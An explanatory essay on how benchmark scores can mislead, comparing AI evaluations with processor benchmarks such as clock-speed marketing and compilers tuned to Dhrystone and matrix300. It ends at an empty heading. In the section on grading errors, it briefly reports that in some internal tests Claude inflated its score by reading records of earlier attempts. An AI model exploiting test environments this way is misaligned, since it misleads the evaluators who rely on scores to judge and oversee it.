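# When AI capability scores stop measuring capability: lessons from processor benchmarks

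## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed task, or set of tasks, that testers run the same way on different systems to compare the results. Computer makers and their customers have used benchmarks to compare machines for decades, and AI developers now use them to compare models. A suite is a group of benchmarks whose results are combined into one overall score. The best-known suites for processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988.

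Benchmark scores for both processors and AI models can keep rising after they stop reflecting what readers want to know. Processor makers and buyers encountered this problem long before anyone ranked language models, and they left a detailed technical record of how it happened and what they tried in response. That record's usefulness for AI depends on what the two kinds of score have in common, which in turn depends on how testers produce them.

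Someone buying a computer wants to know how fast it will run the programs they use, and a company choosing an AI model wants to know whether it will do the company's work. SPEC tells buyers that the ideal test would be their own application with their own data, but that this is often impractical because it may be hard to isolate the relevant part of the application or remove confidential information from the data. So buyers use published scores to infer how well a computer will run their own application. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that automated AI benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

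A benchmark's validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and nearly useless for another. The SPEC CPU suites consist of compute-heavy programs, including ocean models and chess engines. A high score is good evidence that a machine will run a similar simulation quickly, but weak evidence about how it will perform as a file server whose owner cares mostly about network traffic. SPEC warns buyers about this limitation.

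An AI example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used it to illustrate their method in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but were less comfortable with readers treating the same scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" in general. For this reason, *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) has evaluators state their claim explicitly at the start. Government evaluators also ask whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*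 (2026) calls external validity.

### Measuring the speed of a processor

A processor works in cycles, and its clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through per second. A 3 GHz processor runs through three billion. A program reaches the processor as a long list of simple instructions, each of which takes one or more cycles on average. The time a program takes follows from these quantities:

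execution time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock speed

University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics* (2025) gives an example of two processors where choosing by clock speed alone would mean choosing the slower one. Processor A runs at 3 GHz and needs 2.0 cycles per instruction, while processor B runs at 2 GHz and needs 1.2. For a billion instructions, A takes 1 billion × 2.0 ÷ 3 billion, or about 0.67 seconds, and B takes 1 billion × 1.2 ÷ 2 billion, or 0.60 seconds.

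The number of instructions depends partly on the compiler. Programmers write source code, which a processor cannot run, and the compiler translates it into instructions. Many different lists of instructions produce the same output, so the compiler can reorder work, merge steps and leave out anything that doesn't affect the result.

SPEC describes an extreme case in which a benchmark runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. One compiler translates the loop as written. Another detects that the loop has no effect on the output and deletes it, so the benchmark finishes a billion times faster on the same machine. Compiler gains are hard to interpret because the same technique is legitimate in ordinary programs, where it removes real waste. Users benefit only to the extent that their own programs contain the same kind of waste.

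SPEC avoids the clock-speed mistake by measuring time directly. For each program, it divides the time a reference machine takes by the time the tested machine takes. The result is called the SPEC ratio, and a higher ratio means a faster machine. In SPEC's example from its 2026 suite, the reference machine ran an Othello-playing program in 37,556 seconds and the tested machine ran it in about 2,956, for a ratio of 12.70.

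SPEC combines the ratios with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, an online history of the suites, gives the run times of an IBM workstation on the 1992 integer suite. Three of the suite's six programs are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Reference machine (seconds) | IBM workstation (seconds) | SPEC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| li (runs Lisp code) | 6,210 | 397.1 | 15.6 |
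| eqntott (builds truth tables) | 1,100 | 38.0 | 28.9 |
| gcc (a compiler) | 5,460 | 413.0 | 13.2 |

The product of the three ratios is about 5,951, and its cube root is 18.1. With all six programs, the workstation scored 17.24. A different reference machine would change every system's score by the same factor, so it would not affect comparisons between systems.

A drawback of the geometric mean is that halving any program's time raises the score by the same proportion, however few seconds it saves. Halving the time for eqntott doubles its ratio and multiplies the three-program score by the cube root of 2, raising it about 26% to 22.8. Halving the time for gcc would raise the score just as much, although it would save 206 seconds rather than 19. An engineer who wants a better score will therefore work on whichever program is easiest to speed up. If that program is eqntott, which builds truth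 tables, a user who never builds them may gain nothing from the 26% rise.

The geometric mean also doesn't predict how long a given workload will take. The University of Utah's *Metrics to Evaluate Performance* gives the example of computer A, which runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and computer B, which runs them in 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but A needs 1,001 seconds to run each program once, and B needs 110. The two computers take the same total time only if the short program runs a hundred times for every run of the long one. Careful buyers look at the results for each program, which SPEC publishes beside the overall score.

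### Scoring an AI system

Most AI evaluations report the percentage of tasks passed, while a processor test reports a time. An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a model with its prompt and tools, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, adds the scaffold, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results so that the model can act in steps. The score measures the model and scaffold together, much as a SPEC score measures a processor together with its memory and compiler.

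SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks. Each task gives the model a real bug report from a public software project and a copy of the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model searches the code, edits some files and submits the result. The grader then runs a set of unit tests that the model never sees. These are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Some of them failed before the original fix and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The model gets credit for a task only if all the tests pass. A model that solves 400 tasks scores 80%.

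Unit tests suit code because a computer can check the outcome. For other tasks, evaluators compare the answer with a stored one, use a second language model to judge it, or pay people to judge it. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching to a stored answer for at least part of the score, while 17.1% used a language model as a judge.

Models give different answers on different attempts, so evaluators often run each task several times, and the percentage passed depends heavily on how they count the results. A model that solves a task on 75% of its attempts will solve it at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but will solve it on all three only about 42% of the time. The model's settings also affect the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that allowing a model more reasoning generally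 raises its performance, at greater cost, and asks evaluators to report the setting with the result.

### Four ways a score stops informing

Suppose one model scores 60% on the coding test and its successor scores 80%. Often the successor is in fact better at fixing bugs. But a score can be uninformative because models already score near the maximum, developers have tuned the system to the test, the grading is wrong, or the test never measured what readers wanted to know.

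A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that readers can no longer use it to tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated only if the differences among the top models fall within statistical error and their scores approach the highest level the test appears to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models bunch together well below that level, in which case later models may well spread out again. On the 500-task test, models that pass 94% and 95% differ by five tasks. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500), or about 1.4 percentage points. A gap smaller than about twice that, or 2.8 points, could easily be luck.

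Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the test was valid, the models may simply have mastered the task. The flat scores become misleading when people read them as a lack of progress. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by the model Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-step coding tests did not capture gains on longer and more complex work. The comparison with processors is loose here because a SPEC ratio has no ceiling, since a run time can always shrink further. Processor tests age mainly because newer machines run bigger jobs than the old test programs represent.

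Fitting a system to a test raises the score without an equal gain on other work. For processors, this often happens through the compiler, whose developers can aim an improvement at one known program. For language models, the best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Bug reports and their fixes are on the public web, and a model trained on a fix may reproduce it from memory. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even where developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process that can happen without contamination, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise a popular benchmark's score and drop the rest, until the remaining techniques suit that benchmark in particular. Part of the gain may still be real, since a technique that fixes the benchmark's bugs will probably fix some others.

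Grading errors can make a score too low or too high. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, the error raised the score instead, because Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records from earlier attempts. On a processor benchmark, a program that hits an error and stops halfway may finish in half the time, so SPEC insists on checking the output.

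A test may also have measured the wrong thing from the start. Clock speed is only one of three factors in execution time, and measuring it accurately does not reveal the other two. In the coding test, the hidden unit tests check how the repaired program behaves, but not whether another engineer could understand the repair or would want to maintain it. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Automated grading probably makes this worse. The International Network warns that it favours whatever a machine can easily score, which may only approximate the ability of interest.

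Saturation is the easiest of these problems to notice on a chart of scores over time because the curve flattens. Testing the wrong thing has no visible effect on the curve. Fitting can keep the curve climbing, and so can a faulty grader if models find ways around it. A faulty grader can also hold scores down. If 50 of the 500 coding tasks have unit tests that reject every correct repair, a model that solves all the others scores only 90%, and readers may mistake the broken tasks for the hardest ones.

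These effects can also raise a score at the same time as real improvement does. The rise from 60% to 80% means 100 more tasks passed. Perhaps 70 of them reflect better debugging, 20 reflect fixes the model remembered, and 10 passed only because the unit tests were too lenient. The chart would look the same if better debugging accounted for all 100.

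## Case history: clock speed as the measure that sold processors

For most of the history of the personal computer, makers advertised processors by clock speed, and for most of that time clock speed rose along with performance. Intel, the largest maker of PC processors, introduced the 5 MHz 8088 in 1979. By late 2004 its fastest chip ran at 3.8 GHz, more than 750 times the 8088's clock speed according to Gruener in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. PCs did become far faster over that period, but in its last few years Intel got part of the extra clock speed from a design that did less work in each cycle, so the advertised number grew faster than performance.

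### Comparisons within a family and between families

Processors in one family share a design and differ mainly in clock speed. A given program runs the same instructions on all of them and takes roughly the same number of cycles per instruction, so clock speed is the only term in the execution-time formula that changes much. In October 2001 the hardware review site AnandTech tested six versions of Intel's Pentium 4 on SYSmark 2001, a suite of office and media programs. The score rose with every step up in clock speed, from 155 at 1.5 GHz to 191 at 2.0 GHz, so a buyer could have ranked the six chips correctly by clock speed alone.

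The clock speed rose by a third, but the score rose by only 23%. *Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines*, a 2002 study by the Intel engineers Sprangle and Carmean, found much the same in SPEC's published results. Between 1.5 and 2.0 GHz, the Pentium 4 turned about 65% of the increase in clock speed into a higher score on SPEC's integer programs. The rest was lost to waiting for main memory, which sits outside the processor and does not speed up with it.

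Clock speed can rank processors from different families in the wrong order, because they also differ in cycles per instruction. A 2.0 GHz processor that needs 2.0 cycles per instruction takes 1.0 second to run a billion instructions, while a 1.5 GHz processor that needs 1.2 takes 0.8 seconds. The first chip would have to run at 2.5 GHz to match the second. Its maker can still advertise a clock speed a third higher than the second chip's, and the cycles per instruction do not appear on the box. If the two chips also use different instruction sets, as Apple's and Intel's did in 2001, the number of instructions needed for the same task differs too.

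### What a longer pipeline buys and what it costs

A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. One stage fetches an instruction, and later stages decode it, find its data and carry it out. Each stage has one clock cycle to do its part, so the slowest stage limits the clock speed. Designers can run the clock faster by dividing the same work into more stages, so that each does less.

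Intel lengthened the Pentium 4's pipeline to raise its clock speed. *Pipeline Depth Tradeoffs and the Intel® Pentium® 4 Processor* (Carmean, 2001) compares the new design with the older one used in the Pentium III. Intel introduced the older design at 733 MHz and the new one at 1.5 GHz on the same generation of manufacturing technology, so smaller transistors cannot explain the doubling. The February 2004 version of the Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, had an even longer pipeline, with 31 stages according to *Marketing blunders of our time* (Harris, 2006).

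| Processor | Pipeline stages | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium III | 10 | 733 MHz at first on this process, 1.2 GHz by August 2001 |
| Pentium 4, first version | 20 | 1.5 GHz at launch in 2000, 2.0 GHz by August 2001 |
| Pentium 4, Prescott | 31 | up to 3.8 GHz |

Longer pipelines lose cycles mainly at branches, the points where a program goes one way or another depending on a result. The processor does not have that result until the branch is well down the pipeline, so it predicts the outcome and starts on the instructions that would follow. When the prediction is wrong, it discards that work and refills the pipeline from the correct instruction. Suppose one instruction in a hundred is a mispredicted branch, and each misprediction wastes as many cycles as the pipeline has stages. Mispredictions then add 0.10 cycles to the average instruction with 10 stages, 0.20 with 20 and 0.31 with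 31.

Waits for memory also take up more cycles as the clock speed rises. Sprangle and Carmean assumed that a fetch from main memory took 165 billionths of a second on average. That is 165 cycles at 1 GHz and 330 cycles at 2 GHz, and the processor may have nothing useful to do for many of them. Designers can reduce the number of waits by enlarging the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, but this takes up space and costs money.

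None of this made a long pipeline a mistake in itself, and Intel engineers Sprangle and Carmean calculated how long it should be. They began with a 2 GHz processor resembling the Pentium 4, whose cycle lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Overhead, such as passing results from one stage to the next, takes about 90 picoseconds, leaving 410 for useful work. Twenty stages therefore do 8,200 picoseconds of useful work. Spread over 52 stages, that work takes about 158 picoseconds per stage, plus the same 90 of overhead. The cycle falls to 248 picoseconds and the clock speed doubles.

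They then estimated how much work per cycle would remain after the change. The longer branch penalty leaves 87%, slower access to the two levels of cache leaves 95% and 90%, and slower arithmetic leaves 98%. Multiplied together, these leave 72%. Twice the clock speed at 72% of the work per cycle gives 1.44 times the speed, and they put the gain from the processor core at about 45%. With main memory included, the gain was 30% to 45%, depending on cache size. Past about 52 stages, the losses exceeded the gains from the faster clock.

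The best pipeline depth for speed alone was therefore more than twice that of the Pentium 4, so Intel's engineers had a sound reason to keep lengthening the pipeline. The designers predicted a large gain in speed, 45%, but a buyer who assumed that doubling the clock speed would double the processor's speed would have expected a gain of 100%.

In a second 2002 study, *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues at the University of Texas and the computer maker Compaq reached a compatible answer by a different method. They measured how much circuitry a signal passes through in one clock cycle, using a unit called the FO4. One FO4 is the time a simple circuit takes to drive four copies of itself, so a cycle's length in FO4 does not depend on transistor size. Intel's clock speeds had risen about 60-fold in twelve years. Faster transistors accounted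 for a factor of eight, and longer pipelines, which cut each cycle from 84 FO4 to 12, accounted for the other factor of seven. The researchers found that the best cycle for integer programs was about 8 FO4, including 2 of overhead, so designers had already made most of the useful reduction. Further pipelining could at best double the speed of such programs.

Their simulations also show how flat the curve becomes near its top. In a simple processor that runs instructions in order, cutting the useful work per cycle from 10 FO4 to 6 raised the clock speed by 50% and performance by about 9%.

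Power played little part in Intel's calculation. Sprangle and Carmean noted only that deeper pipelines would use more of it. The circuits that store results between stages draw power each time the clock ticks, and a deeper pipeline has more of these circuits and more ticks per second. When designers consider power as well as speed, the best pipeline is far shorter.

Chu (2001), in *AMD Is Playing a Risky Numbers Game*, put the Pentium 4's work per clock cycle 20% below the Pentium III's. On that figure, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 did about as much work as a Pentium III would have done at 1.6 GHz. The Pentium III had reached 1.2 GHz, so Intel's top clock speed had risen by 67% and its top performance by perhaps a third. This calculation is rough because the loss per cycle varies from program to program, but it suggests that users got about half the advertised increase.

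### Apple's demonstration

The best-known attack on clock speed as a measure came from Apple, whose Macs had lower clock speeds than competing PCs. On 18 July 2001, at the Macworld Expo in New York, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, gave the same task to a Mac and a PC. The Mac, with an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 processor, finished in 45 seconds, while the PC, with a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4, took 82 seconds. Jobs called the habit of judging processors by clock speed the "megahertz myth". Low End Mac, a site for Mac users, reported that the G4 was 84% faster on a Photoshop project and more than twice as fast at rendering a video. On stage, Apple attributed the difference mainly to the processors' pipelines, which had seven stages in the G4 and 20 in the Pentium 4.

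The times imply that the G4 spent about 39 billion cycles on the job and the Pentium 4 about 139 billion, or 3.6 times as many. Pipeline length can hardly explain all of that difference, because Intel's engineers expected a pipeline two and a half times longer to reduce work per cycle by 28%. The G4 also had what Apple called the Velocity Engine, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. This suits image editing very well and probably explains much of the remaining difference.

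Apple chose the task. In its press release of the same day, Apple (2001) stated that its top model, with two 800 MHz processors, ran Photoshop "up to 83 percent faster" than the 1.7 GHz PC. In a footnote, it based the figure on "commonly used operations" in Photoshop 6.0 but did not list them. Apple claimed about the same advantage for this two-processor machine as for the single-processor one on stage, which suggests that the result depended heavily on the choice of operations. When Apple made similar claims for new Macs in January 2002, *New PowerMacs* (2002), a post on the weblog USS Clueless, objected that nobody could repeat the test because Apple disclosed neither the operations nor the PC's setup. It also raised the suspicion that Apple had used an old version of Photoshop without the improvements for the Pentium 4.

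The demonstration showed that a chip with half the clock speed could outperform its rival on a real program. But it didn't show how often that would happen with other programs, so it was of little help to customers who never used Photoshop.

### AMD's model numbers

AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, had the same problem as Apple, but its chips ran the same software as Intel's, which made fair comparison much easier. In October 2001 it launched the Athlon XP, whose fastest version ran at 1.53 GHz while Intel was selling a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. In AnandTech's launch review, the Athlon XP scored 198 on SYSmark 2001 against 191 for the Pentium 4, a lead the reviewer considered within the margin of error. On the office half of the suite, it scored 184 to the Pentium 4's 171. It also encoded a test video at 49 frames per second, compared with 45 for the Pentium 4.

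The Athlon XP's overall SYSmark win depended on a patch from AMD. One program in the suite, Microsoft's Windows Media Encoder, could run faster by using a set of instructions called SSE. Both chips supported SSE, but the encoder used it only if the processor identified itself as made by Intel. The patch made the encoder use SSE on AMD chips too, and AnandTech tested with it installed. Without it, the Athlon XP scored 182 and lost. AnandTech defended the patch, saying it fixed a bug without changing the workload, but warned manufacturers not to take benchmarking into their own hands. The patch did not affect the office result, because those programs did not use SSE.

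AMD sold its 1.53 GHz chip as the "Athlon XP 1800+" and left the clock speed off the box. According to unnamed sources cited by eWeek, AMD set the model numbers using 14 benchmarks that covered 34 applications, gave equal weight to visual computing, games and office work, and scaled the 1800+ model's results to those of a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4. InternetNews' *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon* reported that the numbers officially compared the new chips only with AMD's older ones, but few people read them that way.

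AnandTech's SYSmark results allow a check on the unofficial reading.

| Model number | Actual clock speed | Score | Score of the Pentium 4 at the implied clock speed | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500+ | 1.33 GHz | 181 | 155 | 17% |
| 1600+ | 1.40 GHz | 185 | 162 | 14% |
| 1700+ | 1.47 GHz | 193 | 169 | 14% |
| 1800+ | 1.53 GHz | 198 | 179 | 11% |

The model numbers were modest by this test, and AnandTech said so. Even without the patch, the 1800+ would have beaten the 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 by 182 to 179. The model number was therefore a better guide than clock speed for choosing between the two companies' chips. AMD also meant it to look like a clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters* reported that AMD would not approve a motherboard whose start-up screen displayed the actual frequency.

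AMD's model ratings became less reliable as the benchmarks behind them aged. By the time AMD reached the 3200+, Tom's Hardware's *High-Flying* found that the ratings rested on 37 benchmarks, some of them four years old, with an old 1.4 GHz Athlon as the baseline. Several were games that hardly anyone played, and AMD had swapped a file in SYSmark. *High-Flying* also criticized the growing gap between model numbers and clock speeds. That criticism is weaker, because AMD had added cache and a faster connection to memory, and both raise the work done per cycle. The old programs were a more serious flaw, because a rating based on them could keep rising without anyone knowing how the chips compared on current software, and AMD was rating the chips it sold.

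### Intel leaves the race

Intel's engineers have been fairly open about why the company pursued clock speed. For The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!*, a reporter asked Intel's Steve Pawlowski whether the Pentium 4's long pipeline had been a marketing decision. "It may have been," Pawlowski replied, "but that's what people bought at the time." Power had not seemed a major problem when the chips drew 40 to 60 watts. It became one when server customers refused to go beyond 130 watts per processor and AMD's Opteron gave reasonable performance on much less power.

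Harris quotes an Intel spokesman who said the design could reach 10 GHz in its lifetime. In March 2004 the company began to play down clock speed and announced that it would label its processors with model numbers too. Tom's Hardware's *Intel* explained that a 3.6 GHz Pentium 4 became the Pentium 4 560, and a 1.8 GHz Pentium M, a laptop chip, became the 745. The first digit stood for the product family and the others for a mixture of clock speed, cache size and other features. Unlike AMD's numbers, these did not estimate performance, and buyers could not use them to compare one family with another. An Intel spokesman admitted to Network Computing's *Hickory Dickory Dock, What Happened To The Clock?* (2004) that the scheme would take "a lot of education".

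The clock-speed race ended in autumn 2004. Intel had already delayed a 4 GHz Pentium 4 from 2004 to early 2005, and on 14 October 2004 it cancelled the chip (Hachman, 2004, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*). A spokesman called it the right decision but gave no specific reason, though an analyst cited by Semiconductor Digest (2004) suspected power and heat. Later that month, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, said in an interview that running ever more transistors ever faster produced too much heat (Gibson, 2004, *Intels Barrett*). He said Intel would instead put several processors, or cores, on one chip, start from its most power-efficient designs and "leave the speed game on the side".

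The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel did not. Its next desktop design, Core, descended from the Pentium III by way of the Pentium M and matched the Pentium 4's performance at little more than half the clock speed. No Intel-compatible PC processor passed 4 GHz until an AMD chip did in 2011.

### The Pentium 4 buyers' lawsuit

The argument over the Pentium 4 continued after benchmarks replaced clock speed. In March 2004 a group of buyers sued Intel and the computer maker Hewlett-Packard over the benchmarks themselves. *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Gibbs Mura, lists allegations that Intel secretly wrote tests to favour the Pentium 4, paid software companies for optimisations that hid its flaws, tested it with faster memory, and disabled features of the Pentium III to make the older chip look worse. The complaint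 named the benchmark suites WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001. In passages quoted in Lilly's *Intel Settles In Class Action Suit, Paying $15 To Pentium 4 Customers*, it accused Intel of presenting tests written in-house as the work of independent third parties.

Intel and Hewlett-Packard denied the claims, and Intel maintained that the benchmarks were fair. The parties settled in June 2014, ten years into the case and the day before the trial was due to start. Intel admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $15 to each eligible buyer of an early Pentium 4 computer and to give $4 million in products or funds for education. A California judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July, and Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, listed a final hearing for January 2015.

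No court therefore decided whether Intel had rigged the tests. The public evidence on SYSmark 2001 is mixed. The encoder that ignored AMD's support for SSE lowered AMD's scores, but the fault was in Microsoft's program. When AnandTech asked AMD about the suite in the summer of 2001, AMD objected only to the encoder and otherwise thought SYSmark a good measure of performance. But AMD may not have known then who had written the tests, and its complaint was mainly about who wrote them.

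### Who knew, and when

People at Intel knew before the Pentium 4 went on sale that it would do less work per clock cycle than the Pentium III. In 2000 an interviewer asked Albert Yu, a senior Intel executive, whether a Pentium III would outperform a Pentium 4 at the same clock speed. Harris quotes Yu as calling this "technically correct" but "artificial". Yu had a point, because Intel designed the Pentium 4 to run at speeds that the Pentium III could not reach. But his answer also meant that the two families' clock speeds were not comparable, and Intel went on advertising both by clock speed.

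Reviewers explained the problem to their readers at about the same time. AnandTech's *Hyper Pipelined Technology*, an article on the new Pentium 4, asked why Intel should not build a 100-stage pipeline immediately, and gave the penalty for mispredicted branches as the reason. In October 2001 Chu wrote that most technically minded PC users no longer judged a processor by its clock speed. That month the trade magazine TWICE quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said that Intel had turned clock speed into a game several years earlier.

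Ordinary buyers were slower to learn that performance depended on more than clock speed, and the companies had little reason to hurry. AMD told AnandTech in the summer of 2001 that it planned to teach the public this, but a few months later it introduced a processor label with a number that looked like a clock speed. The Tom's Hardware reviewer who covered the launch predicted that Intel would not help create a better measure, because it benefited from the old one. Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, said at a developers' conference around 2002 that there was more to life than gigahertz, but the labels did not change for another two years.

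In 2004, advertising clock speed stopped helping some of Intel's products. Nathan Brookwood, an analyst interviewed by Tom's Hardware about the new labels, pointed to Centrino, the laptop line built around the Pentium M. Intel wanted to sell it to home users, but its clock speeds were much lower than the Pentium 4's. Business customers had accepted the difference once Intel explained it. After years of Intel's advertising, home buyers might well have assumed that the more efficient chip was the slower one.

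## Case histories: compilers tuned to single test programs

Timing real programs, as SPEC does, avoids the problem with clock speed, but the score then also depends on the compiler. Manufacturers know the test programs in advance and many write their own compilers, so an engineer can raise the company's score by tuning the compiler to one test program, even if no other program runs faster. Compiler engineers did this with Dhrystone, a small benchmark of the 1980s, and then with programs in five of the suites SPEC released between 1989 and 2017.

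### How far one program can move a suite

SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so making one program k times as fast multiplies the score of an n-program suite by the nth root of k. The first suite, SPEC89, had ten programs, so making one of them five times as fast raises the overall score by 17%, and doubling its speed raises the score by 7%. Later suites were split into integer and floating-point halves (floating-point programs calculate with fractions as well as whole numbers), and speeding up one program raises a half's score more when that half has fewer programs.

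| Speed of one program | 6 programs (1992 integer suite) | 10 programs (SPEC89) | 12 programs (2006 integer suite) | 14 programs (2000 floating-point suite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | +12% | +7% | +6% | +5% |
| 5 times as fast | +31% | +17% | +14% | +12% |
| 9 times as fast | +44% | +25% | +20% | +17% |
| 100 times as fast | +115% | +58% | +47% | +39% |

According to Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because it is relatively immune to variation on individual programs. It is less sensitive to such variation than the ordinary average. If nine programs have a ratio of 80 and the tenth jumps from 80 to 730, the ordinary average rises by 81% and the geometric mean by 25%. But 25% is still a large increase, slightly more than the Pentium 4 gained on SYSmark from a clock speed a third higher.

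### Dhrystone

Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone in 1984 to measure the integer speed of small machines. It is a synthetic benchmark, a program that does no useful work and only repeats a mix of operations that Weicker thought typical of real programs. The score is the number of passes through the mix per second.

Two changes in compilers spoiled Dhrystone, and they deserve different judgements. The first was the removal of dead code, meaning calculations that do not affect the output. Compilers that could analyse a whole program at once became common in the mid-1980s, and they deleted parts of Dhrystone. *gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995), a collection of postings by a co-founder of SPEC, treats this as a legitimate advance that happened to ruin a small test. Benchmark writers learned to print a result that depended on all of the computation, and Dhrystone went from version 1 to version 2.

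The other change was to string copying. Dhrystone spends much of its time copying a text exactly 30 characters long. An ordinary copying routine has to work for text of any length, so it checks for the end as it copies. One compiler for Intel's i860 processor detected that the text was a constant, padded it to 32 bytes, aligned it in memory and replaced the routine with four instructions, two that loaded 16 bytes each and two that stored them. Mashey put the resulting Dhrystone score 30% to 40% above what one would expect from the chip.

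The optimization was correct and could in principle have sped up any program that copied a constant string, but few would have gained much. Mashey had examined a great many programs and had never seen one that spent 40% of its time copying strings, or one whose strings were all 30 characters long. In most programs the text is not known at compile time, so the compiler cannot use the four-instruction version.

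Other compilers went further. One for a Motorola chip generated code that relied on Dhrystone's strings starting at convenient addresses in memory, so a legal change to the string made the program crash. Mashey also describes a Fortran compiler that searched its input for the name "DONGARRA". Jack Dongarra wrote Linpack, another popular benchmark of the time, so a compiler that found his name could assume it was compiling Linpack and emit perfect code.

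Engineers found such tricks by altering the benchmark slightly or by reading the instructions the compiler had produced. Mashey thought that reading the instructions was sometimes the only way. No organisation controlled Dhrystone's source code or reviewed the scores, so nobody could withdraw a result. SPEC's founders responded by building a suite of real programs whose outputs a machine could check.

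### matrix300

One of the ten programs in SPEC89, matrix300, was hardly more realistic than Dhrystone. It multiplied matrices (grids of numbers) with 300 rows and 300 columns. In *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*, Gee, Hill and colleagues attributed about 99% of the program's running time to one small block of code.

SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, because its matrices were too big to fit in a cache. Each one took up 720,000 bytes (90,000 numbers at 8 bytes each), more than five times the size of a 128-kilobyte cache, which was huge for 1989. A program that multiplies matrices in the obvious way goes through the whole second matrix for every row of the first. By the time it starts on a new row, the cache has discarded the numbers it needs, so the processor fetches all 90,000 from memory for each of the 300 rows.

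Cache blocking avoids most of these fetches. The compiler rearranges the loops so that the program works on small square blocks and finishes with each one before moving on. If the blocks are 50 by 50, three of them (two to multiply and one for the result) take up 60,000 bytes and fit in the cache together. The program then fetches each number from main memory about six times instead of 300. It does the same multiplications but spends far less time waiting for memory.

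Several manufacturers bought or developed compiler technology that sped up the SPEC test program matrix300. The best known was KAP, a tool from Kuck & Associates that rewrote Fortran programs before the compiler translated them. Case's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* puts the gain on matrix300 at a factor of five or more, which raises the overall score by at least 17%.

*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, has the most informative figures, because they come from one machine with two compilers. On an IBM Powerstation 550, changing the compiler raised the SPEC ratio (speed relative to a reference computer) on matrix300 more than ninefold, to 729.8. Eight of the ten programs hardly changed. The other exception was nasa7, a collection of small numerical routines that also responded to blocking. IBM used special compiler options for these two programs only. Ratios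 on the rest of the suite ranged from just over 30 to just over 140, so a buyer who relied on the matrix300 result would have greatly overestimated the machine's speed on other programs.

SPEC published the ratio for every program, so anyone could see that matrix300's was several times higher than any other on the chart. The method was also public knowledge, since KAP was a commercial product.

The defence of cache blocking is strong. Case called it an important improvement in compiler technology, legitimate and useful in many environments. Case later added, in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (1995), that the KAP results were relevant to sites whose work resembled matrix300. Much scientific computing depends on multiplying large matrices, and a laboratory that ran such programs through KAP could get the same kind of gain. For that laboratory, the new score was more accurate. Most other buyers got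 an exaggerated idea of the improvement, because matrix multiplication made up a tenth of the suite but much less of their work.

SPEC dropped matrix300 but did not restrict the compilers. Some of the 14 programs in the floating-point half of its 1992 suite still multiplied matrices as part of a larger job. Matrix300 also had its input numbers written into the program itself, so an aggressive compiler could have computed much of the answer during compilation. SPEC closed this loophole by having all the 1992 programs read their input from disk.

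Comparing scores on the old and new suites gives a rough idea of how much programs like this one had raised the old scores. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the 1992 floating-point suite than on the 1989 one, and Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17% lower. The suites also differed in other ways, so blocking cannot explain all of either drop. Case found manufacturers still quoting SPEC89 numbers eight months after the new suite came out, usually because those numbers were higher.

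### eqntott and Intel's corrected scores

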